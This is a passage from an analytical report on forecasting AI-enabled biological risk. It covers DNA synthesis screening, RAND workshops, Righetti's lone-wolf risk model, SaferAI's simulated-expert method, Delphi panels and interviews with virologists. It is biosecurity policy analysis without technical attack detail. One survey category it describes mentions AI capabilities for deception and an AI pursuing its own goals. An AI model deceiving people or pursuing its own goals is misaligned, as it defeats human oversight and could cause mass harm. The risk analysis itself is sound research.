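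*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in the journal Science, includes three specialists' reactions to the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but that some of its key terms were vague and a determined attacker could still evade it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried that it applies only in the United States, doesn't cover machines already in use, and does nothing about ways of producing a dangerous pathogen that don't need made-to-order DNA.

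*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes screening initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. That seems plausible for large suppliers, but less so for small ones that sell only in their own countries.

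Advocates of screening don't expect it to become universal soon. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, defines success as more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) adds the condition that a bad actor must not be able to tell easily which suppliers would let an order through. Under that condition, 80% might be enough. If attackers could tell, they would go to the remaining 20%, and the protection would be far weaker than the percentage suggests.

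If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' answers would put the risk under today's safeguards between 0.4% and 1.25%. The figure within that range depends on how much of the reduction they credited to closed weights, which can't be determined from their estimate for the whole package.

### What experts favoured in RAND's workshops

The institute chose which measures to ask about. RAND, an American research organisation, ran workshops in 2025 and 2026 where experts could propose their own measures, and their list was rather different.

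RAND and NTI held the first meeting in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside an international summit on AI, with about 25 experts from government, industry and research. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes its three sessions, which covered risk thresholds and mitigations, research priorities, and collaboration. The institute's survey finished the same month, so both groups gave their answers before the virology test results that surprised the forecasters.

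The participants' main recommendation was to stop arguing about broad scenarios and agree on measurable warning signs, each tied to a response fixed in advance. For example, if a model passes a certain test, its developer must restrict access to it. Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, say that participants wanted such "if–then" rules so that governments and companies could act in time even when nobody can fully quantify the risk. According to NTI's account, technical experts would also have to agree on the red lines, and policymakers would have to back them.

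This attitude to numbers differs from the institute's, but each approach supplies something the other lacks. Deciding which test result should trigger which response requires a view of how much danger the result implies, and a forecast conditional on that result is one way to state that view. The forecasters could say that two measures would bring the risk back to 0.4%, but not when to introduce them.

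Participants in Paris also supported access controls, auditing and safe environments for testing AI tools. Many of the eight actions they proposed were institutional, including coordination between agencies, international standards, and points of contact through bodies such as the World Health Organization. RAND's summary does not list synthesis screening among the eight actions. The omission is weak evidence of participants' views on screening, because the organisers convened the meeting to discuss AI governance.

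RAND's team gave participants a questionnaire before the Paris workshop, so individual written answers exist. But RAND's summary reports themes rather than counts, and doesn't distinguish what people wrote beforehand from what they said in the room. It reports "strong support" for the if–then approach, which could mean that 24 of 25 people ticked a box, or that several persuasive speakers argued for it and nobody objected. A tally would settle this, and would also show whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

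RAND and an organisation called Helena held the second workshop in Washington on 14 and 15 January 2026. Its 22 participants included AI researchers, people from the biotechnology industry, biosecurity experts and ethicists. They worked in small teams, each drafting measures for one part of the problem, such as model capabilities, supply chains or gaps in governance. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams also worked out how each measure might fail and what trade-offs it would involve. The institute's survey included no comparable exercise, because it asked respondents to assume that the measures were already in place. The workshop produced a varied portfolio of measures, but the portfolio doesn't show which ones most participants would prioritise.

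*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and specialists had to respond to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Such exercises can reveal that a plan fails under pressure, but they don't measure how much participants think a safeguard would lower the risk. The scenario does illustrate a limit of customer checks, since a legitimate laboratory would pass them all and could still have an accident.

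Two further lists come from authors' own assessments, not from polls of experts. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) collected proposals from earlier reports and rated them by feasibility and impact. Their top seven strategies include removing dangerous knowledge from models, filtering the inputs and outputs of specialised biological design tools, paying people who report safety flaws and, before making a sequence, checking records of how the customer designed it. A ban on open weights is not one of the seven. This result is compatible with the forecasts because the institute's respondents judged what a ban would achieve if it existed, while Dettman and colleagues also judged whether a measure could be put in place.

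The other list, from an August 2026 RAND report, has nine strategies. According to Owens, they include tiered access to the most sensitive biological data, so that legitimate scientists could still use it, and preparing public health services well enough that an attack looks less worthwhile.

These workshops and lists are less independent than they look. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua co-wrote the reports on both RAND workshops and the paper by Dettman and colleagues, and Steph Guerra, lead author of the August report, also worked on the Washington proceedings. This overlap is normal in a small field, but it means that a measure can appear on four lists because the same few people find it convincing, rather than because many independent groups agree.

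The workshops also considered what happens after a release, which the institute's two measures leave out. Whether an outbreak grows large enough to count in the forecasts depends partly on vaccines, hospitals and early detection. Dettman and colleagues listed better disease surveillance among their seven priorities, and Gronvall, who called screening only one tool among many, wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Such spending would also help against natural outbreaks and accidents, and against an attacker who used an open-weight model and avoided every screened supplier.

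## Building a risk estimate from separately judged parts

Two people may both put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% for opposite reasons. One may think that many people could make a dangerous virus but almost nobody wants to, and the other that many people want to but almost nobody could. A direct forecast doesn't show this difference, just as a single forecast for two safeguards doesn't show what each contributes. Decomposition shows it because experts judge each step between an intention and an epidemic separately. A model then multiplies their answers to estimate the overall risk.

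In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace this method to the Reactor Safety Study, an engineering analysis that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Reactor disasters were too rare for analysts to estimate their probability by counting past cases, so they broke the disasters into smaller failures that engineers could observe, gave each failure a probability and combined the results. Jackson and colleagues warn that this works well only when analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Analysts can do this much more fully for a reactor than for a population of possible attackers.

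### Righetti's six factors

Righetti built the most detailed public model of this kind for biology at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. It covers one route to an epidemic, an attack by a "lone wolf", which Righetti defines as one to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. The formula is

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D.

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try.
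- L is the share of them who could make a known virus about as complex as influenza in a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, such as suppliers' checks and the police.
- R is the share who would actually try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, with more than 10,000 deaths.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

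The first five factors give the annual chance of an epidemic. Righetti works it out separately for three groups and adds the results.

| Central estimate, without advanced AI | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| O: would get past the obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
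| R: would try that year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| E: release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Annual chance, multiplied out | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The evidence behind these figures is very uneven. American statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world, support the number of people fairly well. The laboratory success rate rests partly on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, in which the answers spanned several orders of magnitude. It also depends on persistence. Righetti estimates that of the people who would work on such a project for a month, about a third would last three months and only 4% would last two years. Because most beginners would soon give up, an AI system would have to help them quickly to make much difference.

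The weakest factor is R, the share who would try. Righetti compares it with kinds of violence that are probably much more common, including attempts to assassinate US presidents and suicides by airline pilots. The survey was little help, because its answers for science graduates, as Righetti summarises them, ran from 0.01 to 100 attempts per million people a year. At the top of that range, 2,000 of the world's 20 million science graduates would be trying to start an epidemic every year. One database that Righetti consulted lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024. Many attempts may go unrecorded, but hardly thousands a year. Judging R separately exposes an estimate this high, which could go unnoticed if a respondent gave only a final probability.

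Righetti estimates E by multiplying three rough judgements (40%, 50% and 80%) and rounding the result up from 16% to 20%. Much of the reasoning comes from private conversations with experts and could help an attacker if published. Readers therefore can't check the model's value for E, though they can substitute their own.

The report is also inconsistent. Its summary tables describe O as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", but the model uses it as the share who get through. The text gives the adjusted estimate for less trained people as 50%, while the tables give 26% in some places and 33% in others. These inconsistencies matter less today than they would if AI improved, because most of today's risk comes from the PhDs.

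### From ranges to a distribution

The 1% figure for science graduates who could make the virus is uncertain, and Righetti's range for it runs from 0.1% to 4%. Monte Carlo simulation carries such ranges through to the final estimate. A computer picks a random value for each factor, with likely values coming up more often, and multiplies them to get one possible result. Repeating this many times (100,000 in Righetti's case) gives a median and a 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

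The computer also needs a shape for each range. Righetti mostly uses lognormal distributions, which are symmetrical in ratios rather than in differences, so the true value is as likely to be at least ten times the median as at most a tenth of it. For shares, which can't exceed 100%, the model uses a related shape with that limit.

The simulation gives a median annual risk of 0.15%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. Multiplying the central estimates in the table gives 0.16%, but the close match is partly luck. The same shortcut gives about 124,000 people able to make the virus and get past the obstacles, compared with a simulated median of 89,000, and about 4,000 deaths a year, compared with a median of 2,000.

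One reason for the mismatch is that a "central" figure is not always a median. Righetti puts deaths in an epidemic between 100,000 and 10 million, with 2.5 million as the central figure. A lognormal distribution with that range has a median of √(100,000 × 10 million), or 1 million, and a mean of about 2.7 million, because a few very large epidemics pull up the average. The central figure is therefore close to the mean. When independent lognormal factors are multiplied, the median of the product equals the product of the medians, so using a mean in place of one of those medians gives an estimate that is too high.

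The other reason is that medians don't add up across groups. Suppose each of three groups contributes 1 attack in two thirds of the simulated runs and 100 in the rest. Each group's median is 1, and the medians add up to 3. But in 70% of runs at least one group contributes 100, so the median of the total is 102. Something similar happens in Righetti's model, where the annual chance of an attack is 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for science graduates and 0.05% for others. These add up to 0.5%, but the simulated figure for all three is 1%.

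Righetti's figure of 2,000 "expected deaths" is the median of the simulated averages, although the term usually means the average over all outcomes. If the results are roughly lognormal, Righetti's interval of 146 to 35,000 deaths implies a mean of about 9,000. A government weighing the cost of a safeguard against the lives it might save should use the mean, which is more than four times the report's headline figure.

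### What the AI scenario adds

Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make the virus within three months from 1% to 11% in a randomised trial, and that in a second test it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. The annual chance of a lone-wolf epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, with an interval from 0.15% to 13%, and the median for deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, the chance would rise only to 1.3%, but the deaths would reach 52,000.

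The trial result accounts for less of the rise to 1.0% than the description suggests. Multiplying the central estimates again, making one change at a time, shows what accounts for the rest.

| Assumption added | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.16% |
| 11% of science graduates can make the virus, instead of 1% | 0.47% |
| AI also doubles PhDs' success and raises other people's tenfold | 0.69% |
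| Science graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The trial would directly support only the first change, which triples the risk. Righetti adds the others because an AI that can teach graduates would probably help other people too, and because easier attacks might tempt more people to try. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the one about motive accounts for nearly half of the total increase, and no laboratory trial could test it. The planning result does not change the calculation. Righetti leaves O as it was, reasoning that AI would help with planning but would also let less capable people get far enough to need a plan.

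O matters much more in this scenario than before, because graduates and other people account for about four fifths of the risk. Using the 50% from Righetti's text instead of the 26% from the table would change the last line to 2.0%.

The number of people able to attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. This is because most of the people added are science graduates or people without science degrees, and Righetti thinks they are much less likely than PhDs to try. Anyone who disagrees can change one number and see the effect in a version of the model that the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute has put online.

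### What the reviewers changed

Righetti then asked six subject experts and five superforecasters for their own values. Righetti chose experts who had taken different positions in print, including a specialist in terrorism, a statistician and a critic of alarm about bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters based on the quality of their answers in its survey. Experts received $1,000 and superforecasters $400 for about five hours' work in March and April 2025.

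Reviewers read a draft of the argument, then gave a low and a high value for every factor and every group. They could see what their answers implied in an interactive model, and their final "all things considered" judgement could differ from that result. They then saw a summary of one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own. Righetti also pointed out clear errors and inconsistencies.

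| | Without advanced AI | With the AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| All eleven reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| The six experts, median | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |

The similarity is less reassuring than it looks because the reviewers could see Righetti's numbers while choosing their own. People tend to stay near a figure they have just seen, and Righetti acknowledges this as a drawback of giving the reviewers the full argument. Their disagreements with the draft are therefore more informative than their agreement. The six experts thought AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, a rise less than half as steep as Righetti's, and would only triple the risk.

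Reviewers' estimates varied widely around the medians, and some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. Reviewers were also less certain about later steps in the chain. Their typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

The written comments show particularly sharp disagreement about two factors: motive and the chance of getting past practical obstacles (O). On motive, four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to turn to terrorism, partly because they tend to be better off, and two argued the opposite. The median superforecaster's range for science graduates was also about three times as high as Righetti's. Five reviewers doubted that O was useful to estimate at all, and one could not see how to separate it from laboratory skill. The second complaint is about the model's structure,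 so better data would not settle it.

Several reviewers also rejected the assumption that all three groups would cause equally severe epidemics. Some expected trained biologists to do hundreds of times more harm than science graduates. If they are right, the model overstates the harm from helping beginners relative to helping specialists, which would change which users a company should worry about most.

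### SaferAI's use of simulated experts

It is difficult to find enough people who understand both AI and a particular kind of attack. SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk, has tried to make up for the shortage by using language models as additional experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's method in six steps.

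Analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of succeeding at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. Next they estimate those quantities for attackers who use little or no AI. They then pick indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores, and experts judge how a given score would change each quantity. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates into an overall risk estimate, such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year".

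The expert judgements come from a modified Delphi study. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range, so the simulation can include each expert's uncertainty as well as the differences between experts. The language models answer the same questions in the role of various specialists. Once analysts link benchmark scores to the quantities in the model, they can update the risk estimate for a new AI system without reconvening the panel. Righetti's model has no such link and would need a new trial.

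SaferAI has tested this approach on cyberattacks, not on biology. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), compares simulated and human experts on one scenario, a ransomware attack on smaller businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. However, according to the paper, the simulated estimates of total risk may be too low. Small gaps in the same direction can compound when probabilities are multiplied. For example, six probabilities that are each 6% too low give a product that is 31% too low.

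The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and this is the more serious problem. Ten characters played by one language model share its training and probably many of its mistakes. If the errors of ten experts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their answers is worth only

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent opinions. A panel like that will produce a narrow range whether or not it is right. Human experts who have read the same papers have correlated errors too, though presumably less so.

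Even if simulated experts' estimates are close to human experts' on one scenario, they may not be on others. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which develops a way of evaluating simulated panels, cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. In SaferAI's study, the human experts thought the risk rose steadily as AI became able to do harder tasks, but the simulated experts' answers sometimes implied that it fell, which makes little sense.

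### Why biology is harder than cyber

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply SaferAI's method to biology in 2026 and concluded that biology differs in kind from cybersecurity. Experts estimating how often intruders get past a company's defences can look at reports of real breaches, and researchers can build a practice network and watch an AI attack it. New data will eventually show whether the estimate is wrong. But an expert estimating how often a novice would succeed at a late stage of a biological attack has to imagine the attempt, because no novice has ever reached that stage. Anterola and colleagues therefore regard the biological estimates as organised prior opinions that no record of attacks can validate.

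This is right about the final probability but too pessimistic about some of the parts. Statistics offices can count science graduates, and a trial with harmless stand-ins can measure something close to L. Murray and colleagues also point out that the absence of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. The argument applies fully to motive and to how far a release would spread. However well experts are questioned about those factors, they will still be reasoning about events that haven't happened.

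Anterola and colleagues add that no published biological study yet combines estimates for each stage, coverage of the whole chain, a clear baseline without AI, and acceptance across companies. Righetti's review arguably has the first three. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem for the European Union, with SaferAI in charge of the risk modelling.

### Errors that multiplication passes on

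Breaking a risk into a long chain of steps can make it look smaller than it is. People hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%, even for steps that almost always succeed. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time, all five succeed 77% of the time, but if experts estimate each at 80%, the product is 33%. Righetti warned the reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy" and asked them for a separate final judgement partly to guard against it.

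Factors that depend on one another cause a similar error. Suppose that a tenth of would-be attackers are highly capable and have a 50% chance of succeeding at each of two steps, while the rest have a 1% chance. The average chance of success at each step is 5.9%, and multiplying the two averages gives a 0.35% chance of completing both. But the same capable people tend to succeed at both steps, so the true chance is 2.5%, seven times as high. Estimating each factor only for people who have passed the earlier steps avoids this error, and Righetti raised O for this reason. Such estimates are hard to make, as the reviewers' complaints about O show. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, models that state which factors depend on which, but these need even more numbers from experts who already struggle to supply the simpler ones.

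The final range of 0.02% to 1.4% is also likely too narrow, because it does not seem to account for errors shared across groups. For PhDs alone, Righetti's ranges imply a 90% interval whose top is about 360 times its bottom, and R accounts for roughly 60% of that uncertainty. Yet for all three groups together, the top is only 70 times the bottom, about what one would expect if the simulation drew each group's values separately, so that a high value for one group often offset a low value for another. Someone who has misjudged how many PhDs want to cause an epidemic has probably misjudged the other groups in the same direction.

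Simulation cannot reveal routes that the model omits. Some of these are alternative ways to complete a single stage. If an attacker can complete a stage in any of three ways, each with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance of completing it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Anterola and colleagues argue that a model with only one of those routes understates the risk, and that experts still disagree about which stages have real alternatives.

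Righetti deliberately left states, larger terrorist groups, laboratory accidents and agents that don't spread from person to person out of the model, and says that the headline figure of 0.15% is best read as a lower bound on biological risk from AI. Because it excludes states, the model would have given no probability to Japan's wartime biological attacks in China, which spread disease.

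## What panels conclude after several rounds of questions

Righetti's reviewers could revise their answers after seeing one another's. This exchange is the main procedure in a Delphi study, and the organisers usually repeat it. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method at RAND in the 1950s, and SaferAI uses a modified version to fill in its risk models. Two Delphi studies from 2026 bear on AI and biological risk. One panel worried most about natural outbreaks, while the other gave a 12% chance of catastrophe, which looks forty times as high as the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3%.

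### From the first answers to the last round

In the first round, each respondent answers alone and can usually add reasons. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers without names. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, the summary typically gives the mean or median answer and a measure of the spread. It often includes the respondent's own previous answer, since they may have given it weeks earlier. Some organisers pass on every written comment, while others pass on only those from people whose ratings were unusually high or low.

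Respondents then answer the same questions again and may change their answers. The organisers repeat this until the panel agrees or another round would add little. *Protocol for a Delphi consensus exercise* gives three rounds as the usual number.

Anonymity is meant to stop a senior or forceful person from swaying everyone else, as easily happens in a meeting. Organisers decide much of the rest of the design. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for medical researchers, says there is still no settled view on how many people to ask, how many rounds to run or what feedback to give, although all of these may affect the result. The stopping rule deserves particular suspicion, because if organisers stop when people agree and ask again when they don't, agreement has more chances to appear than disagreement does.

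### Why answers move closer together

Suppose a respondent puts an annual risk at 20%, learns that the panel's median is 0.3%, and writes 2% in the next round. The respondent may have learned about a control from someone's comment, or may just have disliked being so far from everyone else, and readers can't tell which from the numbers alone.

A panellist can reasonably move towards the group's answer without hearing a new argument. If the other panellists know as much about the subject, their answers are evidence and deserve some weight. But if everyone on the panel has read the same few reports, panellists who move towards the group are counting the same evidence several times.

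Written reasons help distinguish learning from conformity, since a respondent who can name the fact that changed their forecast has probably learned something. Organisers could also show half the panel only the reasons and the other half only the numbers. In the survey about the laboratory trial by Parry and colleagues, forecasts narrowed after respondents saw both the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so nobody can separate the two effects.

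*Development of routine-data-compatible quality indicators for the management of osteoarthritis*, a 2025 Delphi study, acknowledges that showing panellists the ratings may have encouraged conformity, but adds that a tendency towards agreement is arguably inherent in the method. This is a fair defence when doctors need a shared standard of care, but a poor one for a forecast, because agreement is useful there only if it makes the panel more accurate.

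Agreement can also rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 8 of 12 panellists (67%) give the same answer, short of a 75% threshold for consensus. If two of the four dissenters leave before the next round, agreement rises to 8 of 10 (80%), and the organisers can announce a consensus. People who are repeatedly in the minority may be the most likely to leave, so organisers should compare the first answers of those who left and those who stayed.

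### Thirteen biosecurity specialists

For *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, researchers in Hamburg and Vienna contacted 25 specialists. Thirteen gave interviews in February 2024, 12 of them answered online surveys, and 10 took part in workshops that April and August. The panel included people from Germany's national public health institute, the Austrian defence ministry, a Swiss laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and the gene synthesis industry. It had no AI specialist, which the researchers later partly regretted.

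The researchers based the first survey, which had 131 items, on the interviews. They then removed the items that had reached consensus and asked the other 121 again. Most experts barely changed their answers, even after reading other people's justifications. Conformity was therefore probably not a big problem, but the panel also learned little from the second round, and the results are close to those of an ordinary survey of 12 people.

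One question asked which biological threats concerned the experts most. The researchers turned the answers into points, with more points for greater concern.

| | Natural pathogen | Genetically modified pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Natural outbreak | 54 | not applicable |
| Accidental release | 42 | 39 |
| Deliberate release | 39 | 31 |

The scores are not probabilities, since an expert could put natural outbreaks first because they happen often, can kill so many people, or find countries badly prepared. Still, accidents scored higher than attacks for both kinds of pathogen. The differences are small for a panel of 12, but they are a reason to take seriously the possibility that accidents make up a good part of the baseline in forecasts of human-caused epidemics.

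The deliberate release of a modified pathogen came last, although the study's main purpose was to find ways to prevent it. The experts may have been thinking of the present. When the researchers asked about the future, 11 of the 12 expected weapons made with synthetic biology to become more relevant than conventional biological weapons within 50 years, and eight of those 11 expected it within ten. These forecasts give little indication of the absolute danger, because one threat can overtake another while both remain small.

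How far the panel agreed depends on what the researchers counted as agreement. For yes-or-no questions, consensus meant at least 80% gave the same answer. For questions with a scale, they used three levels of agreement and called two of them "tendential consensus". The last column of this table shows how often 12 people picking points on a five-point scale at random would meet each rule.

| Level of agreement | At least 75% of answers fall on | Chance with random answers |
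|---|---|---|
| Consensus | the same point | 0.03% |
| Strong tendential consensus | two neighbouring points | 6% |
| Weak tendential consensus | three neighbouring points | 54% |

Random answers would get the loosest agreement label more than half the time, so that label is almost no evidence that experts agree. Three of the questions used a three-point scale, on which every possible set of answers would qualify. The two stricter levels are more informative.

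The panel agreed, by the strictest standard of consensus, that the main weaknesses were poor awareness of the risks, insufficient biosecurity training and inadequate checks on who may enter high-security laboratories. It also agreed that biosafety law was sufficient in 2024 but that existing rules and safeguards would not keep up with synthetic biology. The experts ranked awareness, education and training as the most effective way to improve biosecurity, with strong tendential consensus. They could not agree on how to raise awareness. Incentives were the leading suggestion, but support for them reached only the weak level of consensus.

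The study's recommendations fall into four groups. Universities and employers should raise awareness, partly through compulsory training on the misuse of research. Laboratories should monitor access more closely, have committees review risky projects, and run exercises in which a team plays the attacker. Regulators should update their rules more often and match oversight to the risk. States should negotiate binding agreements on biological threats from AI and strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no formal way to check compliance.

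It is unclear how much of this the panel would endorse, because the experts only sketched ideas in the August workshop and the researchers later developed them into detailed proposals. The proposals also came from the part of the study without anonymity, Delphi's main protection against group pressure. The researchers tried to limit that pressure in the workshops by splitting the experts into small groups, but the experts objected and preferred to talk all together. The proposals leave out mandatory screening of DNA orders, one of the two measures in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, although a co-founder of the gene synthesis industry's screening consortium sat on the panel.

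### 272 specialists in AI risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked a much larger panel about 24 kinds of risk from AI. They recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries, and 214 of the specialists completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, respondents saw charts of the answers, anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries of the comments. The survey form already contained each person's previous answers, so keeping an answer was easier than changing it.

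At least a few respondents kept ratings that differed from the group's. "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating," one wrote about false information. The published comments are a selection, so they can't show how common this was.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

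Two of the 24 categories could include a biological attack. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do mass harm with malware, autonomous weapons, explosives, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities of the AI itself, such as deception, hacking and weapons design, which might cause mass harm through misuse, accidents or the AI pursuing its own goals. The two overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either.

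| Mean probability of catastrophe over five years | Experts claiming expertise | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |

Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the second scenario short to avoid anchoring respondents on numbers that would mean little to them. Respondents may therefore have imagined quite different policies, so the fall from 21% to 12% can't be attributed to any particular safeguard.

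An outcome counted as a catastrophe if it involved more than 1 million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or more, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, or a global collapse of democracy. In a comment on weapons and cyberattacks, one expert justified a catastrophic rating by cyber losses alone. The expert thought these were already far above $20 billion a year, a threshold apparently reached by spreading the $100 billion over five years. Anterola and colleagues used an estimate of about $500 billion for yearly cyber damage, so AI would need to be responsible for only 4% of it to meet that threshold. An expert who reasoned this way could put the probability of catastrophe near 100% without considering biology.

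The response format may also have raised the estimates. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes are often reluctant to leave one empty, and putting five points in the last box means a 5% chance of catastrophe. Even with mitigations, the panel's mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people.

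The percentages also do not represent a consensus. Saeri and colleagues set a strict standard of agreement for other questions but none for these, and they report that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. If all 84 experts answered, the interval for weapons and cyberattacks implies a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers lie from the mean) of about 29 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. Since nobody can answer below 0%, some experts must have given very high probabilities, and the median was probably well below 21%. Anyone could check this against the study's data, which are online.

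### Comparing 12% over five years with 0.3% a year

The first step is to put both figures on the same time span. If the risk is the same every year, a 12% chance over five years corresponds to an annual risk of

1 − (1 − 0.12)^(1/5) ≈ 2.5%.

In the other direction, 0.3% a year becomes 1 − 0.997⁵, or about 1.5%, over five years. (The 1.5% that experts gave for a world in which AI matches the best virologists is a different figure, an annual risk.)

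| Forecast | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic, baseline | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Human-caused epidemic, if AI matches the best virologists | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| AI weapons and cyberattacks, pragmatic mitigations | 2.5% | 12% |
| AI weapons and cyberattacks, business as usual | 4.6% | 21% |

After conversion, the apparent fortyfold gap between 12% and 0.3% shrinks to about eightfold, and the gap for business as usual shrinks from seventyfold to about fourteenfold. The conversion is rough because the Forecasting Research Institute asked only about 2028, and its respondents may expect other years to be safer or more dangerous.

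Some other differences between the studies help explain the gap. The AI panel's category includes cyberattacks and every other kind of weapon, whereas the institute asked only about epidemics. The AI panel's figures are means, which a few high answers can pull up, and the institute's are medians. The respondents also differ. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, perhaps especially about their own specialities. They also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

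Other differences should have made the AI panel's figure lower, which makes the gap harder to explain. The panel's threshold for deaths is 1 million, ten times the institute's. The panel also counts only harm involving AI, while the institute's survey includes epidemics that people cause without it. The financial threshold complicates this, because an epidemic that killed only 100,000 people might well cost $100 billion and so meet the panel's criteria.

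The death toll used to define a catastrophe can greatly affect estimates of its probability. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. They still describe their own results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a range wide enough to cover the whole eightfold gap.

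One person could consistently accept both the 12% and the 0.3%. Suppose they put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% over five years. Even if AI were involved in every such epidemic and each was catastrophic, epidemics would account for only about an eighth of the 12%. Cyberattacks and other weapons would have to account for the rest. The experts' actual split is unknown because Saeri and colleagues kept all weapons in one category to avoid overburdening people who already had 24 risks to consider.

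## What virologists and other working biologists say

Only eight of the 46 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey were laboratory biologists who claimed no expertise in biosecurity. Researchers have mostly studied such scientists through interviews and broad questionnaires, in which they give many reasons for their views but few usable probabilities.

### Twenty interviews in mid-2024

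*Virologist Opinions* (Walsh and Gronvall, 2025) reports on interviews conducted between May and July 2024. Walsh and Gronvall approached 84 people. Seventy-five had published on virology policy, and the other nine came from referrals and university websites. Fifty-four never answered, six declined because they were busy or felt they knew too little about AI, and three agreed but then stopped replying. That left 21 interviews of about 45 minutes each. Walsh and Gronvall excluded one, with an epidemiologist who had little hands-on virology experience, and analysed the other 20, of which 19 were with academic virologists, all at American institutions.

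Very few interviewees knew much about the current policy debate on AI and the life sciences, even though they were recruited largely for having written about virology policy. Virologists who never write about policy probably know even less. Walsh and Gronvall had also planned to ask about ways of evaluating AI, such as red teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Most interviewees were unfamiliar with these methods, so after the first few conversations the researchers asked a narrower question about evidence instead.

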